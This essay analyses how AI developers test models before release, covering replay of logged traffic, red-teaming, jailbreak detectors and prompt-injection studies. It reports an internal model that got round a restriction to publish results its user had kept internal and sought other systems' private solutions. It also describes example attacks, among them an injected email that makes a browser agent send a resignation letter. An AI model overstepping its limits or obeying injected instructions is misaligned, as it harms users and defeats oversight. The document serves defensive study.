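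The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable where the candidate differs most from its predecessor. In one of OpenAI's checks, GPT-5.4 repeated its own work with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. This check avoids most of the difficulty because a model repeating its own work will often issue similar commands, so the old record remains useful for longer. The later forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach is stronger evidence, though an unfinished version of Sol had produced some of the prefixes.

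### A model that worked for hours

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. They involved an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

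Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to report results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark called for public submissions. After about an hour, it got past a restriction and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve. OpenAI points out that every step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

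OpenAI does not specify whether the evaluations that missed these failures included replay, so the case isn't direct evidence against the method, but it does illustrate a difficulty. Earlier models had attempted the same benchmark, so a log could well have contained the opening request. To reveal the failures, though, a replay would have had to let the candidate work for an hour in an environment with the same weakness as the real one. A model that imitates tools can't be expected to reproduce a weakness nobody knows about, but a copy of the real environment might contain it if the developer copied the affected part.

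The length of a test matters even if its environment is perfectly realistic. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. The chance of at least one such action is about 0.2% in a 20-step test and about 39% in a 5,000-step job. The risk may also rise during the job. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It concludes that evaluations should match the length of real tasks as well as their distribution.

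Failure rates per 100,000 replies are hard to compare when tasks differ greatly in length. A ten-second reply and a ten-hour reply each count once, although the longer one gives the model far more opportunities to fail. If users start to delegate longer jobs, the rate per reply can rise even if the risk per step stays the same.

After the incidents, OpenAI paused access and built adversarial evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

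Like the Challenging Prompts, these replays start from known failures, so they can't estimate ordinary failure rates. A rerun may not reproduce the original failure, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a failure recurs in half of all reruns, a later model with the same fault has a 50% chance of passing one rerun and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

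OpenAI says that improving the model's results on the incident-based evaluations also made it behave more safely in use, but gives no figures. These evaluations let a developer test later models on situations missing from the older logs. However, the developer can build them only after some model has encountered those situations, and a successor that can work for days longer will encounter others that the evaluations don't cover.

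## Attacks that are not yet in the logs

Unlike people who give a new model longer jobs, attackers look for what it will get wrong. They try one input after another to make the model break its rules, keep whatever works, and start again when the developer blocks it. The inputs that arrive after release therefore depend on the candidate's weaknesses.

In the earlier notation, an attack a adds D_X(a) × p_X(a) to the failure rate after release. Attackers can raise both factors. They search for inputs with a high p_X(a), then raise D_X(a) by repeating and sharing the ones they find.

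Suppose a strange wording occurs once in every 10 million logged messages, and the candidate model gives a harmful reply to it 80% of the time. The wording adds 0.008 failures per 100,000 replies, and a replay of a million messages would probably miss it. Then somebody posts it on a forum, and a month later 1 in 10,000 messages uses it. It now adds 8 failures per 100,000 replies, which would raise an overall rate of 10 per 100,000 to about 18, although the model hasn't changed.

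This wording was in the old traffic, so it belongs to the covered part of the failure rate, and a developer could in principle correct for the change by giving it a weight of 1,000. But before release, nobody could have known which of the many rare wordings in the log would become popular.

The less an attack resembles those in the log, the less replay can show about it. If people used the same attack on the old model, replay shows how the candidate model responds to that exact wording. If attackers later change the wording or disguise, replay shows only how the candidate handles the original. If the attack arrives through a feature the old model lacked, such as reading email, the log contains no input of that kind, so replay shows nothing about it.

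### Old attacks on a new model

Replaying even an exact copy of a known attack can make the candidate look safer than it is. Suppose attackers have 100 wordings of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to break its own rules. Each wording has a 10% chance of working on any given model, independently of whether it works on others. The attackers find about ten that work against the old model and share them, so the log fills up with those ten.

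When the developer replays the ten successful wordings on the candidate, only about one works. The candidate is still as vulnerable as the old model, even though it seems to have fixed 90% of the problem, because attackers who tried all 100 wordings again would find about ten that worked, mostly different ones. Real models are more alike than these two, so more of the old attacks would carry over. But developers often train new models to resist known attacks, which lowers those attacks' success rate without necessarily helping against others.

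Replay also can't show how an attacker would adapt to the candidate over a longer attack. A logged attempt may contain several refusals from the old model and the attacker's response to each one. The candidate might have refused in different words that gave the attacker a better idea of what to try next. Replay ends after the candidate's first reply, so the attacker never gets to use that information.

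*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate detector to block suspicious text. The defences' original tests mostly used either a fixed collection of attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the method they thought most likely to beat it. In their search method, a language model proposes changes to a set of attacks, a program scores the results, and the better attacks go into the next round. Another method trains the attacking model on its successes and failures. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

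The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Against these two defences, a fixed set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while the search method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist such attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

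A few defences were harder to beat. The search method beat a detector called PIGuard 71% of the time. It beat MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it.

These rates are for a very determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked detectors, their search method used the detector's confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Few users would try this hard, but once one person has found a working attack, others can copy it without repeating the work.

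A production log is as fixed as a benchmark when it is used to test a candidate model, because the people whose attacks it records were adapting to the old model. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 messages are attacks, and the logged attacks succeed against the candidate 1% of the time. The replay estimate is then 0.5 successful attacks per 100,000 replies. If attackers send the same number of attacks but adapt them to the candidate and succeed 95% of the time, the real rate is 47.5 per 100,000.

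### How quickly jailbreaks change

The size of this error depends partly on how quickly attackers change their methods. If most of them keep using last month's jailbreaks, last month's log will be a reasonable guide to ordinary misuse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime* using detectors, classifiers that try to recognise jailbreaks before the chat model answers them. A detector isn't a candidate model, but the tests show how well a system prepared on old attacks handles later ones.

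They needed jailbreaks in the order in which people had used them. Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. From 188 archived copies of the site, covering late February to late December 2023, they reconstructed the votes for 76 jailbreaks. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day from a simple model of how attacks spread, which has two types of user:

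- Novices use whatever is well known. They choose a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, v.
- Experienced users follow the latest trend. They choose with probability proportional to the rate at which a jailbreak is gaining votes, dv/dt.

Each draw was equally likely to come from either type. This gave about 3,000 jailbreak prompts. Piet and colleagues added about 900 more that they had checked by hand, taken from a collection gathered on Reddit, Discord and other sites. They attached a different harmful request to almost every one. For ordinary traffic, they used 19,650 WildChat messages from the same ten months.

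In one study, a detector was trained on the first month of messages and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A second version labelled each new week's messages itself, then retrained on those labels and all the earlier data, treating its own labels as correct. With both versions set to flag one harmless message in 1,000, the unchanged detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

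Self-training works when attacks change slowly enough for the detector to label most of the next week's attacks correctly. It also needs enough human labels to start with. With only one week of human labels and monthly retraining, the self-trained detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks when set to flag three harmless messages in 1,000, compared with 4.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

The data probably make attacks look easier to follow than they are. The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat contain only 76 different jailbreaks, so each appears about 40 times on average with different requests attached. Piet and colleagues dated each jailbreak's first appearance to the day it had the most net votes, which leaves out the earlier period when few people knew about it. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The results therefore apply best to popular, widely copied attacks.

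To find attacks that don't resemble anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring. It starts with messages that received a harmful reply. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each asking for a different type of harm, and reports a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five types of harm. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with false alarms on 1% of harmless messages.

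Active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but better on attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that defeats a model's safety training. The dataset contains no attacks from either program. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN, while active monitoring caught 79% and 51%.

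A developer could use this technique in replay by extracting the jailbreaks from logged messages and trying each on the candidate with several new requests. That would show whether an old jailbreak still works with other requests, even if it failed with the original one. It would also test variants that nobody had sent. But active monitoring can detect a new kind of attack only after somebody has used it.

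### A guardrail that learns from its misses

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail, a small model that checks the inputs and outputs of a larger one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates this guardrail when threats get past it in live use.

Once Sangfor's staff have confirmed a new threat and collected at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system checks these, keeps mainly those that are difficult for the current guardrail, and trains a new version. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models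 writing the examples are weak in such languages, and people had to take over.

Ming and colleagues followed six of the threats in detail. Three disguised familiar harmful requests using classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical symbols. The other three were harmful subjects the guardrail hadn't learned to recognise, such as help with gambling. The researchers measured the guardrail's performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the guardrail misses threats or blocks harmless messages.

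To check that the guardrail hadn't just learned patterns specific to Sangfor's customers, the researchers also reproduced a published attack for each disguise. The guardrail had not been trained on these attacks. The table gives F1 scores just before and just after the guardrail was trained on each disguise.

| Disguise | Sangfor's traffic, before | Sangfor's traffic, after | Published attack, before | Published attack, after |
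|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 77.3 | 92.4 |

So learning from one set of attacks helped a great deal with another set that used the same disguise, which is good evidence that logged attacks can prepare a system for variants. It isn't evidence about new disguises, because in each case the guardrail had just trained on the disguise used in the published attack. Ming and colleagues were also testing their own system on threats they had selected.

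Sangfor's staff did not find all the threats through the logs. Ming and colleagues considered automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so the staff gathered these from customers' reports, internal red-teaming, recent research and security forums. A program searches the traffic for new harmful subjects by looking for groups of unusual conversations, but it passes a group to the staff only once the group contains at least 30. If an attack makes up one message in a million and the service handles a million messages a day, collecting 30 examples takes about a month.

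A model developer can limit how long an attack keeps working by updating the model after release. A forecast made before release can't limit this. But these updates don't improve the forecast, because each one comes only after a threat has got past the old version.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A jailbreak comes from the user, so a log of user messages will at least contain the jailbreaks that people tried on the old model. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, an email or other content that the model will read while working for somebody else. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) points out that such an attack may work without direct input from the user. When a developer first lets a model read email, everyone who can send an email to its users gains a way to attack it.

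OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example attack on a browser agent that can click and type for the user. The user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While looking through the inbox, the agent finds a malicious email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

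The log might contain thousands of harmless requests for out-of-office replies. Replaying them would reveal this failure only if the simulated inbox contained a malicious email. If the old model couldn't read email, there is no recorded inbox. If another model simulates the inbox, as in OpenAI's simulations of coding work, making it more realistic won't help much, because a realistic inbox will almost never contain such an attack. Instructions could also be hidden in attached files, which OpenAI's main replay study left out.

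OpenAI found the attack with a model it had trained to attack the agent. This model could test a draft attack in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports. OpenAI used these strategies to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it then released to all users of the browser. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

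In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected group of tests, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded on all of them, though there were hundreds of participants and only one program. Each kind of search evidently finds attacks that the other misses, so a developer can't assume that either has found every attack, let alone that a log of ordinary use contains them all.

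How often a model encounters prompt injections is separate from how well it resists them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, and checked all the matches. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

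With further cases from two other sources, the collection came to about 15,400 injections. Many site owners were trying to protect their content, identify automated visitors or disrupt programs that collect their text, and others wanted AI systems to praise a product. Most did not try to steal anything, and only 13 injections tried to extract confidential information. Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models that had to summarise web pages. The models followed the hidden instructions in at most 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and the smaller models followed them most often. When the page's structure was intact, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

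On these figures, an ordinary replay would reveal little. An agent that opened a million pages resembling this crawl would meet about eight with injections. Even if it obeyed 8% of them, the expected number of failures would be 0.6, so a replay of that size would contain no failures slightly more than half the time. If most conversations need no browsing, the agent in a replay also opens far fewer than a million pages.

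Google scanned several monthly versions of the same public archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of cases, so the rise may be from a small base. Most of the attacks were crude, and Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. It expects attacks to grow in both number and quality as agents become more useful targets.

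Both scans probably undercount injections. They look for familiar phrases, so they can miss an injection that is worded differently. They also cover public web pages but not private email, which an attacker targeting one person would be more likely to use. The measured rates describe what an agent would have encountered on the open web that winter, and an attacker can change the rate for a given victim by sending a single message.

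### New attacks made from old parts

One defence of replay is that few attacks are really new. An attacker may combine a role-play, a way of hiding text and a harmful request that are each already familiar. If most new attacks are like this, a large log already contains their parts, and a candidate that handles all the parts should be able to handle future attacks.

Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. Another 144 appeared only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next injection from the same sources would need a new template is 144 divided by about 15,400, or 0.9%. Weekly retraining worked in Piet and colleagues' study for a similar reason, since most people copied attacks that were already popular.

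The 0.9% figure is probably too low, because a search for familiar phrases misses injections that use none of them. The figure also weights every injection equally, so a joke copied onto a thousand pages counts a thousand times as much as one carefully written attempt at theft, which may do far more harm.

The second half of the argument is much weaker. Suppose there are 20 disguises, 20 delivery methods and 20 harmful aims, which make 8,000 combinations. A log of only 20 attacks could include every part once, but it would cover just 0.25% of the combinations. A candidate might refuse all 20 logged attacks and still fail when one of the disguises appears with a different delivery method. D_Y is zero for a combination that has never occurred, even if the log contains all its parts.

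Ming and colleagues' results allow a rough test of how much experience with some attacks helps with others. The guardrail learned to recognise harmful requests disguised in mathematical symbols last. Its F1 score on these started at 58 and reached only 69 after five rounds of training on other threats. Training on the symbol disguises themselves then raised it to 97. Two of the five earlier rounds covered other disguises, but training on classical Chinese lowered the score by half a point and training on role-play raised it by only two. The harmful requests underneath the disguises were mostly familiar, so this is a case where experience with earlier attacks ought to be enough.

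In Piet and colleagues' study, a detector trained on ten months of human jailbreaks caught only about one in eight automated attacks. These attacks may use parts that no human jailbreak contains, which would make them more novel than attacks that recombine known parts.

Nasr and colleagues' results are the most damaging to the argument because their attacks were not fundamentally new. They adapted existing ideas to each defence, and defences that had stopped almost every attack in a fixed set still failed. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's own task. Attackers can evidently succeed even if they only recombine what they already know.

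Developers can combine jailbreaks and injections from the log in ways that no user has tried, then run the results on the candidate. This could expose many failures that replaying the original conversations would miss. As with red-teaming, though, the share of these attacks that succeed would not be an estimate of how often such failures will happen after release.

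## What red-teaming adds and how the two methods combine

A red-teamer can write a message that no user has ever sent, or hide an instruction in a web page before any user has browsed with the new model. Replay is limited to inputs from the log, but it samples them in proportion to how often they occur, so it can estimate a failure rate.

Red-teamers instead look for any input h for which p_X(h), the candidate's chance of failing, is high. If they find an attack that works in eight attempts out of ten, they have roughly measured p_X for that input. To estimate how much that input will add to the failure rate after release, they would also need D_X(h), how often people will send it, which they can't learn by searching.

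According to OpenAI, a developer sets up the infrastructure for replay once and can then reuse logged prefixes and existing graders. Targeted tests take more manual work, but OpenAI considers them better for failures that are rare and severe.

### Operational and debug testing

Software engineers faced a similar choice long before chatbots existed. In operational testing, they feed a program the inputs it will get in normal use, in the same proportions, and wait for it to fail. In debug testing, they pick inputs that they think will break it. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared the two by how often the program would still fail after the testers had fixed everything they found.

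They divide the failing inputs into failure regions, each of which is a set of inputs that one fix would repair. Let q be the chance that a random input from normal use falls in a region, and d the chance that a single debug test does. If the program has only one such region, its expected failure rate after T tests is:

q × (1 − q)^T with operational testing

q × (1 − d)^T with debug testing

Debug testing is therefore better when d is larger than q. If a fixed budget buys T_D debug tests or T_R operational tests, and both chances are small, debug testing is better when:

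d × T_D > q × T_R

Suppose a developer can afford either 300 red-team attempts or 300,000 replays. A failure occurs once in a million conversations, but red-teamers trigger it once in 100 attempts. On average, red-teaming would find the failure three times and replay would find it 0.3 times. The chance of missing it altogether is about 5% with red-teaming and 74% with replay. If the failure instead occurred once in 10,000 conversations, replay would find it 30 times on average and would be the better choice.

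Most programs have many failure regions, and the testers who find the most failures don't always leave the most reliable program. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one large region that causes failures in 1% of uses and five small ones that cause failures in 0.1% each. To bring the total down from 1.5% to 1% or less with six tests, testers must find and fix the large region or all five small ones. Debug testers aim one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testers. But they reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for operational testers.

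Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that users would hardly ever meet.

Which method is better can also change as testing continues. Another of their examples has one region with a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 with a rate of 0.01% each. The debug testers are good at finding the large region and very bad at finding the others. After 400 tests, the expected remaining failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. After 10,000 tests, it is 0.19% with debug testing and 0.07% with operational testing. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) accordingly treats the two as parts of one strategy.

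Replay is operational testing with an out-of-date profile, because its inputs come from the old model's users. Write q_i(Y) for the chance that an input from the old traffic falls in region i, and q_i(X) for the same chance after release. If the developer replays T prefixes and fixes whatever fails, the expected failure rate after release is:

Σ q_i(X) × (1 − q_i(Y))^T

If users of the old model could never reach region i, then q_i(Y) is zero and the region contributes all of q_i(X), however large T is. Red-teamers with a nonzero chance d_i of hitting the region reduce its contribution to q_i(X)(1 − d_i)^T. This is the strongest reason to use red-teaming on a model with new abilities.

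The debugger's nightmare is also less of a problem when the failures are attacks. Frankl and colleagues assume that each region's failure rate is fixed, but attackers who learn of a weakness can make a rare failure common. Frankl and colleagues also count failures without considering how much harm each one does, though they suggest applying their results separately to failures of different severity. A red-teamer who finds a way to steal passwords has done useful work even if no ordinary user would stumble on it.

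Frankl and colleagues conclude that operational testing has almost no chance of finding the remaining failures in extremely reliable software, so only debug testing offers any hope of improving it. But they note that if debug testing does make the software reliable enough, the testers can't show it, because their results aren't a sample of normal use.

### How much a test result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should change someone's mind about a model. In one example, an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.05%. The tester doesn't know which of the two they have. They try 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and get no harmful replies. The probability of this result with the unsafe model, divided by its probability with the acceptable one, is:

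(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A factor of 0.77 is about 0.38 bits. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the model was unsafe should lower that to about 44%.

If exactly one of the 520 replies is harmful, the ratio becomes:

(0.001 / 0.0005) × (0.999 / 0.9995)^519 ≈ 1.54

This is about 0.63 bits of evidence and raises the probability from 50% to 61%. So one harmful reply is stronger evidence than a clean run, but both are weak.

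The order reverses when failures are more common. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, a clean run provides 3.8 bits and a single harmful reply 2.8. At these rates, the unsafe model would produce about five harmful replies in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three, so even a single harmful reply is evidence that the model is the acceptable one. Kaur notes that the harmful reply points to the acceptable model here. The comparison of 3.8 with 2.8 bits therefore does not show that a clean run can outweigh evidence that a model is unsafe.

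Replay uses far more than 520 prompts. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate p, and p is small, n failure-free replies provide about 0.72 × n × p bits of evidence that the rate is acceptable rather than unsafe. When p is 0.1%, 200,000 failure-free replies provide about 144 bits, which is overwhelming evidence. Even a million provide only 0.07 bits when p is one in 10 million. Both figures apply only to inputs like those in the log.

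The same calculation works for an adaptive campaign, in which red-teamers use each result to plan their next attempt. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the ratio is:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

That is 3.17 bits, enough to lower a tester's belief that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. In Kaur's earlier example, with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tester would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get as much evidence. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% to illustrate the calculation and did not measure them for any real campaign.

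If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, neither success nor failure is evidence of which kind the tester has. With rates of 90% and 85%, five independent campaigns that all fail provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failed campaign in the original example. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same attack succeeds against models the developer considers acceptable. The adaptive attacks that broke most of 12 defences more than 90% of the time could be poor at distinguishing good defences from bad ones, even though they revealed real weaknesses in each.

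The comparison with 4,400 prompts also depends on "unsafe" meaning the same thing in both tests, but a campaign would be unlikely to succeed against 90% of models with a harm rate of 0.1% and only 10% of models with a rate of 0.05%. A campaign tests whether a model has a weakness that a determined person can exploit, while a fixed set of prompts measures how often the model fails on those prompts. Three bits of information from one test therefore can't replace three bits from the other.

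Developers can also easily overcount their evidence. In a campaign where each message builds on the last, a hundred messages count as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. Fixed prompts can also provide less evidence than their number suggests if they are similar. If a test set consists of groups of 25 similar prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones.

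To measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, the developer needs a model known to have the weakness. Kaur reports that companies often build such models but rarely publish the success rate. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure, because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable. If the candidate recognises the test and behaves better than the reference model did, a failed campaign provides less evidence than the formula implies.

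The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the developer begins with even odds. The test then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that takes 9,204 clean prompts. With red-team campaigns that succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it takes three failed campaigns in a row.

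### What red-teaming can't establish

Red-team results are a poor basis for estimating failure rates, even when a developer publishes exact numbers. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As Kaur points out, this means nobody can work out the rate per response.

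Kaur also compared two public test sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. The harmful requests had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries, so they are clearly unlike ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

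Red-teamers also find only what they think of and have time to try. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) reports that earlier automated methods, which repeatedly alter a set of starting prompts, mostly worked within predefined categories and attack styles. Its own method has the program write as different people, both security experts and ordinary users. This widens the range of attacks tried, but the program still has to come up with the people.

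The number of attempts red-teamers can make matters as much as their imagination. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, red-teamers who make 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it. After release, users who together make 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find it.

A model may recognise a red-team exercise as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A request for a bomb recipe may make a model suspicious, but it would do so after release too, so the test is still realistic. An email account with only three messages is less realistic, because a real user's account would rarely look like that. If the nearly empty account makes the model more careful, the red-teamers will underestimate the danger.

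Red-teamers can also misjudge whether an attack succeeded. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines services that run attacks automatically, points out that an agent's reply may seem to comply with an attack even though the agent never took the harmful action. An agent can also leak a file without mentioning it in the reply. Red-teamers therefore need a record of what the agent did and a clear definition of success.

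A failed search also cannot prove that nothing is left to find. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini make this point about all software testing that doesn't try every input. Developers can get a rough idea of what remains by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 attacks, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's attacks. If it also found half of all attacks, there are 30, and five are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the second team was as likely to find attacks the first team missed as attacks it found. Attacks that are hard for one team are usually hard for the other, so the true total is probably higher.

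Red-teamers can test many of the inputs missing from a log, because the ideas behind them are already known. For example, if a new model can read web pages and the old one couldn't, the log will contain no pages with hidden instructions, however much of it is replayed. But the idea of hiding instructions in a page is public, so red-teamers can write one in an afternoon. Red-teaming is no better than replay at finding attacks that depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

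The developer can also reduce a red team's limits before release by hiring people with other skills, giving the team more time or showing it newly published attacks. The log of the old model's traffic changes only by what users add in the last few weeks.

### Starting an attack search from real conversations

Developers can use logged conversations as starting points for attacks, which gives red-teamers realistic material they would struggle to write themselves. Suppose the candidate can now browse, and the user from the earlier example, who is tiling a kitchen, asks it to find the cheapest suitable tiles.

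The developer first draws prefixes from the log at random, keeps those where the candidate uses the browser, and then decides what the attacker may change. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, where the attacker writes the user's messages, from indirect ones, where the attacker changes part of a web page, file or tool response. In the tiles example, the developer leaves the user's messages unchanged and lets an attacking model write some text on one shop's page. The text might tell the candidate to open a web address that contains the user's name and home address, which would send both to the site's owner.

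The candidate then carries out the user's request. A judge checks the record of outgoing connections, and the attacking model uses the result to revise its text. This continues until an attack works or the budget runs out.

An attack that works in the kitchen conversation may depend on details of that conversation. A real attacker usually can't see the conversation or revise the page for each visitor. The developer should therefore keep the attack text unchanged and try it once in each of several hundred other conversations. *Agent Hacks Agents* includes a similar test, which keeps the ideas found during the search unchanged and allows one attack on each new case.

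If those conversations are a random sample of the ones in which the candidate browses, the share where the attack works, v, estimates how vulnerable ordinary browsing is. Let e be the share of browsing conversations in which the candidate meets the attack after release. If attackers don't target the more vulnerable conversations, the attack's failure rate will be about:

e × v

If an attack succeeds in 5% of the browsing conversations that contain it, it succeeds in 0.05 per 100,000 browsing conversations when one in 100,000 contains it, and in 5 per 100,000 when one in 1,000 does. Red-teaming provides the success rate, but how often the attack appears depends on what attackers do. A developer can at least publish the success rate and show what the overall rate would be for several assumed frequencies of the attack.

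As in any replay, the user's messages are real, but the environment can still look fake. The UK AI Security Institute used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check how realistic its test scenarios were. A developer could compare simulated browsing sessions with real ones in the same way.

Red-teaming that starts from logged conversations adds attacks on a new feature to the ordinary requests already in the log. It doesn't add requests that only users of the new model will make, because the starting conversations come from the old model. The variety of attacks is also limited by what the attacking model can generate.

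### Keeping found attacks for later tests

Once red-teamers have found an attack, the developer can save it with its surrounding conversation and run it on every later candidate to catch a fixed weakness if it comes back. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a set of 50 to 200 test cases, including adversarial ones, that is small enough to run after every change.

The developer has to count red-team attacks separately from the replayed sample. If someone added 200 attacks to 200,000 random prefixes and half the attacks worked, the estimated failure rate would rise by about 50 per 100,000, even though nobody knows how often users will encounter these attacks.

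A candidate trained to resist the saved attacks may also pass all 200 without being much safer. Starting a new search from those attacks helps because the attacking model can look for variants that still work. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes fixed sets as useful for comparing models, but also scores an automated red team on whether its findings work again in independent trials and how far they differ from known attacks.

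Replay can also check what a fix has done to ordinary conversations. Fixes to language models may cause new failures, although Frankl and colleagues assumed they never do. Commey gave Qwen 2.5, a small open model, 30 tasks that required answers based on supplied documents. It passed 26, but only nine after Commey added some general rules to the user's prompt. These rules weren't a defence against attacks, and 30 tasks are a small sample, but the result shows how a sensible-looking instruction can damage unrelated work. A developer who adds a rule to stop one attack can replay the same ordinary prefixes with and without it and count the new refusals and mistakes.

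None of this helps against a completely new attack, but an attacker has to find one, because the developer checks for the old ones every time.

### Releasing to a small group first

Some gaps remain until people use the model. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) argue in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that developers can't anticipate every relevant input before deployment. They recommend controls and continued testing while a model is in use. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small share of users and monitors what happens before deciding whether to give it to more.

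The early conversations show what people ask the new model to do, how they respond to its replies, and what real tools return. The developer can run the frozen graders on these conversations, search them for new kinds of failure, and add their prefixes to the log for the next replay.

A staged release finds failures by letting them happen to real people. To have a 95% chance of seeing a particular kind of failure, however rare, the developer needs enough conversations to expect about three cases of it. Letting users encounter the failure is acceptable if it is a false claim about tile prices, but the developer has to use other means to look for failures that could kill someone.

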